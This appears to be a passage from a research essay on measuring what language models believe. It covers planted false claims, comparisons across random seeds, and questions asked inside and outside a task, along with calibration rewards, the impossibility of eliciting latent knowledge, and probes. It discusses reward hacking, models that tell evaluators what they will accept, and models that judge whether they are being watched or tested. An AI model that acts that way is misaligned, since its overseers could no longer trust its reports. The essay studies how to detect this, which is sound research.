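| Planted claims | Only the score matters | Shared reasoning spreads accuracy | Planting wears off | The domain matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library, scored | 30% | 30% | 45% | 35% |
| Library, unscored | 85% | 45% | 45% | 35% |
| Cooking, scored | 30% | 30% | 45% | 60% |
| Cooking, unscored | 85% | 45% | 45% | 60% |
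| Own circumstances, scored | 30% | 30% | 45% | 85% |
| Own circumstances, unscored | 85% | 45% | 45% | 85% |
| True claims, unscored | 90% | 90% | 45% | 90% |

A large gap between scored and unscored claims in every domain would support the argument. If unscored false claims faded almost as fast as scored ones while the true claims survived, that would count against it, since general reasoning would then be correcting errors that don't affect reward. If the true claims faded too, the model would be forgetting what it learned from the documents. It is also plausible that unscored claims about the library would fade while unscored claims about the model's circumstances persisted. We would expect this mixed result if shared reasoning helps mainly with beliefs that resemble scored ones.

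The experiment could still mislead. A model might learn the habit of writing notes for engineers while keeping its belief about the filter, so step 4 uses unfamiliar questions. Planting an error can also create habits that natural errors lack. The model in which Chauhan and colleagues planted an error never wrote a task that left the limit off the list, whereas the original model did so in 79 of 150 tasks on the same topics.

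### Compare models that score equally

Developers can also look for beliefs that the score does not determine, without planting any themselves. They train several models that differ only in the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. They then keep the models that score equally well and ask each one the same questions.

Suppose that six of ten coding agents consistently say that a filter reads their logs and four say that an engineer does. Whatever the truth is, at least four are wrong, and the error has not noticeably lowered their scores. Researchers have to ask each agent many times to check that its answer is stable.

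Alexander D'Amour and colleagues described the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained models that did equally well on ordinary test data but differed much more on unfamiliar data, such as eye scans from a type of camera not used for the training data. The training data had not determined how the models would handle such cases.

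Language models show a similar pattern. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. The models converged faster and more reliably on frequent tokens than on rare ones. This fits the idea that models converge on what training tests often, but frequent words such as "the" may also be easier to predict. After a period of divergence, larger models converged again late in training, while smaller ones never did.

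A few seeds may not be enough. *PolyPythias* (2025) studied fifty pretraining runs of models with 14 to 410 million parameters. Most developed very similarly, but a few were outliers. Nobody is likely to pretrain a frontier model fifty times. Developers could repeat only the post-training, but all the models would inherit the same errors from pretraining.

When models disagree, some of them are wrong. The method's main weakness is that models that learn from the same text can share a false belief, so their agreement doesn't show that they are right.

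### Ask the same question inside and outside the task

A model may be able to judge evidence correctly but fail to do so during a task. To test for this, researchers can show a fresh copy of the model a piece of evidence from a long transcript, as Anthropic did when it found the gap between 79% and 1% for Mythos 5.

Such a gap suggests that the model has the ability to be accurate and that training has not made it use that ability in this setting. But the context may contain good reasons for a different answer. Suppose a fresh copy starts with even odds and concludes from one output that a system is 80% likely to be real. The output is then four times as likely if the system is real. A model whose prompt made it 95% confident in a simulation should reach:

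odds of real = (5 / 95) × 4 ≈ 0.21

That is a probability of about 17%. If the model outputs 1% during the task, only the difference needs another explanation.

Researchers should also ask the same explicit question in both settings, since a model's output may not reflect everything the model has detected. They can then remove one part of the context at a time, such as the prompt, the plan or the record of earlier actions, to see which removal changes the answer.

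Even a consistent answer may not predict what the model will learn. Jose and Stastny asked models to judge their own transcripts of reward hacking, in one version from a third person's perspective. Models trained on the documents approved of the cheating more in both versions, but still became more misaligned after reinforcement learning.

### Reward accuracy in one domain

The last method tests directly whether accuracy spreads from one domain to others. Developers reward a model for accurate answers in a domain where they have an answer key, then measure its accuracy in domains they did not reward. Training with the Brier reward made confidence more accurate, and the improvement carried over to other factual questions.

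Developers could extend the test by asking about matters further and further from the training questions, ending with the model's own circumstances. They can mark those answers because they know, for example, who reads the model's logs. They should also give a second copy the same amount of training with an ordinary reward, to rule out the effects of training in general.

If an engineer reads the logs in every test case, a model could score well just by becoming more suspicious, so in half of the cases a filter should read them instead. A failure to improve would be harder to interpret than an improvement, because the reward might have been too weak or the domains too far apart. Even if the model improved, it might be reporting what it expects the developers to accept rather than what it believes.

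### What behaviour leaves open

Most of these methods infer a belief from behaviour. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove that such inferences have limits even under generous assumptions. They assume that an agent always chooses the action its world model predicts will have the best expected result. They also assume that this model correctly predicts the effects of every action in the training environment, and that observers can see all these effects.

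Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. Blood pressure affects the illness, and so do patient characteristics that nobody observes. Now suppose the patients also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Two world models can agree completely about training and still disagree about these patients:

| Situation | Good outcomes with A | Good outcomes with B |
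|---|---|---|
| Training, according to both models | 40% | 60% |
| Blood pressure fixed, according to one model | 20% | 80% |
| Blood pressure fixed, according to the other | 80% | 40% |

The agent would choose B under one model and A under the other. From its behaviour in training, observers can conclude only that it expects B's advantage for these patients to be between −40 and +80 percentage points. At least one of the models is wrong, and training in the original environment cannot correct it.

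Bellot and colleagues also consider beliefs about harm. By their formula, the medical AI might believe that B never harms a patient who would have done well on A, or that it harms as many as 40% of all patients in this way. The AI's behavior can constrain its beliefs about fairness even less. Whatever it does, it might believe that its patients would have done equally well as members of another group.

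Observing the agent in more environments narrows the range. Richens and colleagues could recover an accurate model from their agent's choices alone because it succeeded at many goals that depended on the same transition. But if the agent learns only that something in its environment has changed, not how, observers can't rule out any of its possible choices.

### Why correct feedback doesn't guarantee honesty

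Asking the agent what it believes would avoid these problems if the agent answered honestly. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* defines an honest answer as the one that is most probable according to the agent's own world model. It proves that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. The theorem has three main assumptions:

1. The evaluator's best guess decides the reward, and it is always right during training.
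2. In at least one situation outside training, the evaluator would be wrong.
3. The training strategy has no preference among agents that perform optimally in training.

The proof compares two goals: giving the true answer and giving the answer that the evaluator would accept. In training these answers always match, so the same behaviour is optimal for both goals, and training may produce an agent with either goal. Outside training, agents with different goals answer differently where the evaluator makes a mistake.

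Suppose an engineer correctly labels 10,000 programs as working or faulty. An agent that predicts whether a program works and an agent that predicts the engineer's label will both score 100%. If a program has a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice, only the first agent will call it faulty.

The theorem shows that a dishonest agent is possible, not that it is likely. Real training may favour one kind of agent, perhaps because it is simpler, which would violate the third assumption. Developers could also select agents by examining their internal states, a method the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem also assumes that agents and developers divide the world into the same variables and mean the same things by their questions, though in practice they may not.

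Rewarding true answers is still worthwhile where developers can check them. The same paper proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with enough information gives true answers exactly when it is honest. But a model that becomes more accurate on every question developers can check may only have learned to predict the answers developers would give.

### Look inside the model

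Probes could help distinguish an honest agent from one that predicts its evaluator. But researchers have to train a probe on statements whose truth they already know. For most such statements, the truth, the model's belief and a typical evaluator's opinion are the same, so a probe that classifies them accurately could be detecting any of the three.

Planted beliefs separate the model's belief from the truth, but *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports that the training that plants them leaves recognisable traces. A probe could respond to these traces instead of the belief. Using fewer documents or mixing in unrelated text reduced the traces, but it also affected how strongly the model held the belief.

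Other tools translate activations into text, usually with a second language model. Their descriptions are easy to read but can contain invented details. For example, 19% of the descriptions mentioned earlier from Anthropic's tool included signs of a real environment. If 15% of its descriptions also included them for tasks with no such signs, most of its findings could be false alarms. Researchers therefore need to measure the tool's error rate on activations whose content they know.

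Finding information inside a model doesn't show that the model uses it. Researchers can test this by changing the relevant activations and checking whether behaviour changes as they would expect from the supposed belief. This can tell them what the model believes, but they need another way to find out whether the belief is true.

### When nobody knows the answer

Developers have no answer key for many moral questions and some questions about a model's own values, but they can still run three kinds of check.

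Researchers can look for contradictions by asking a model the same question in different ways. If it answers yes when asked whether a doctor may lie to a dying patient, but no for every example of such a lie, at least one of its answers is wrong. But consistent answers can also be false, and training a model to be consistent may remove the contradictions that would have exposed its error.

Researchers can also measure calibration on related questions that have known answers. If a model makes factual claims about medical ethics with 70% confidence and about 70% of them are correct, that is some reason to take its confidence seriously on nearby moral questions. This inference assumes that the model makes the same kinds of mistakes on both, which is least likely when training had an answer key for the factual questions but only raters' opinions for the moral ones.

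Finally, they can compare methods. Suppose a yes-or-no question has two equally likely answers, and a probe, a direct question and an experiment on behaviour each identify the right one 80% of the time. If their errors are independent and all three agree, the chance that they are right is:

0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³) ≈ 98%

If the methods always make the same mistakes, the figure is still 80%. Some shared mistakes are likely, since the methods examine the same model and researchers often tune them on the same known facts. Using another model may not help much. Chauhan and colleagues took answer keys from a model that they knew lacked the planted errors, but it made the mistake about "the *k*-th smallest" on its own in 5% to 34% of the relevant tasks. And if the methods measure what the model believes, they could all identify a belief correctly even though the belief is false.
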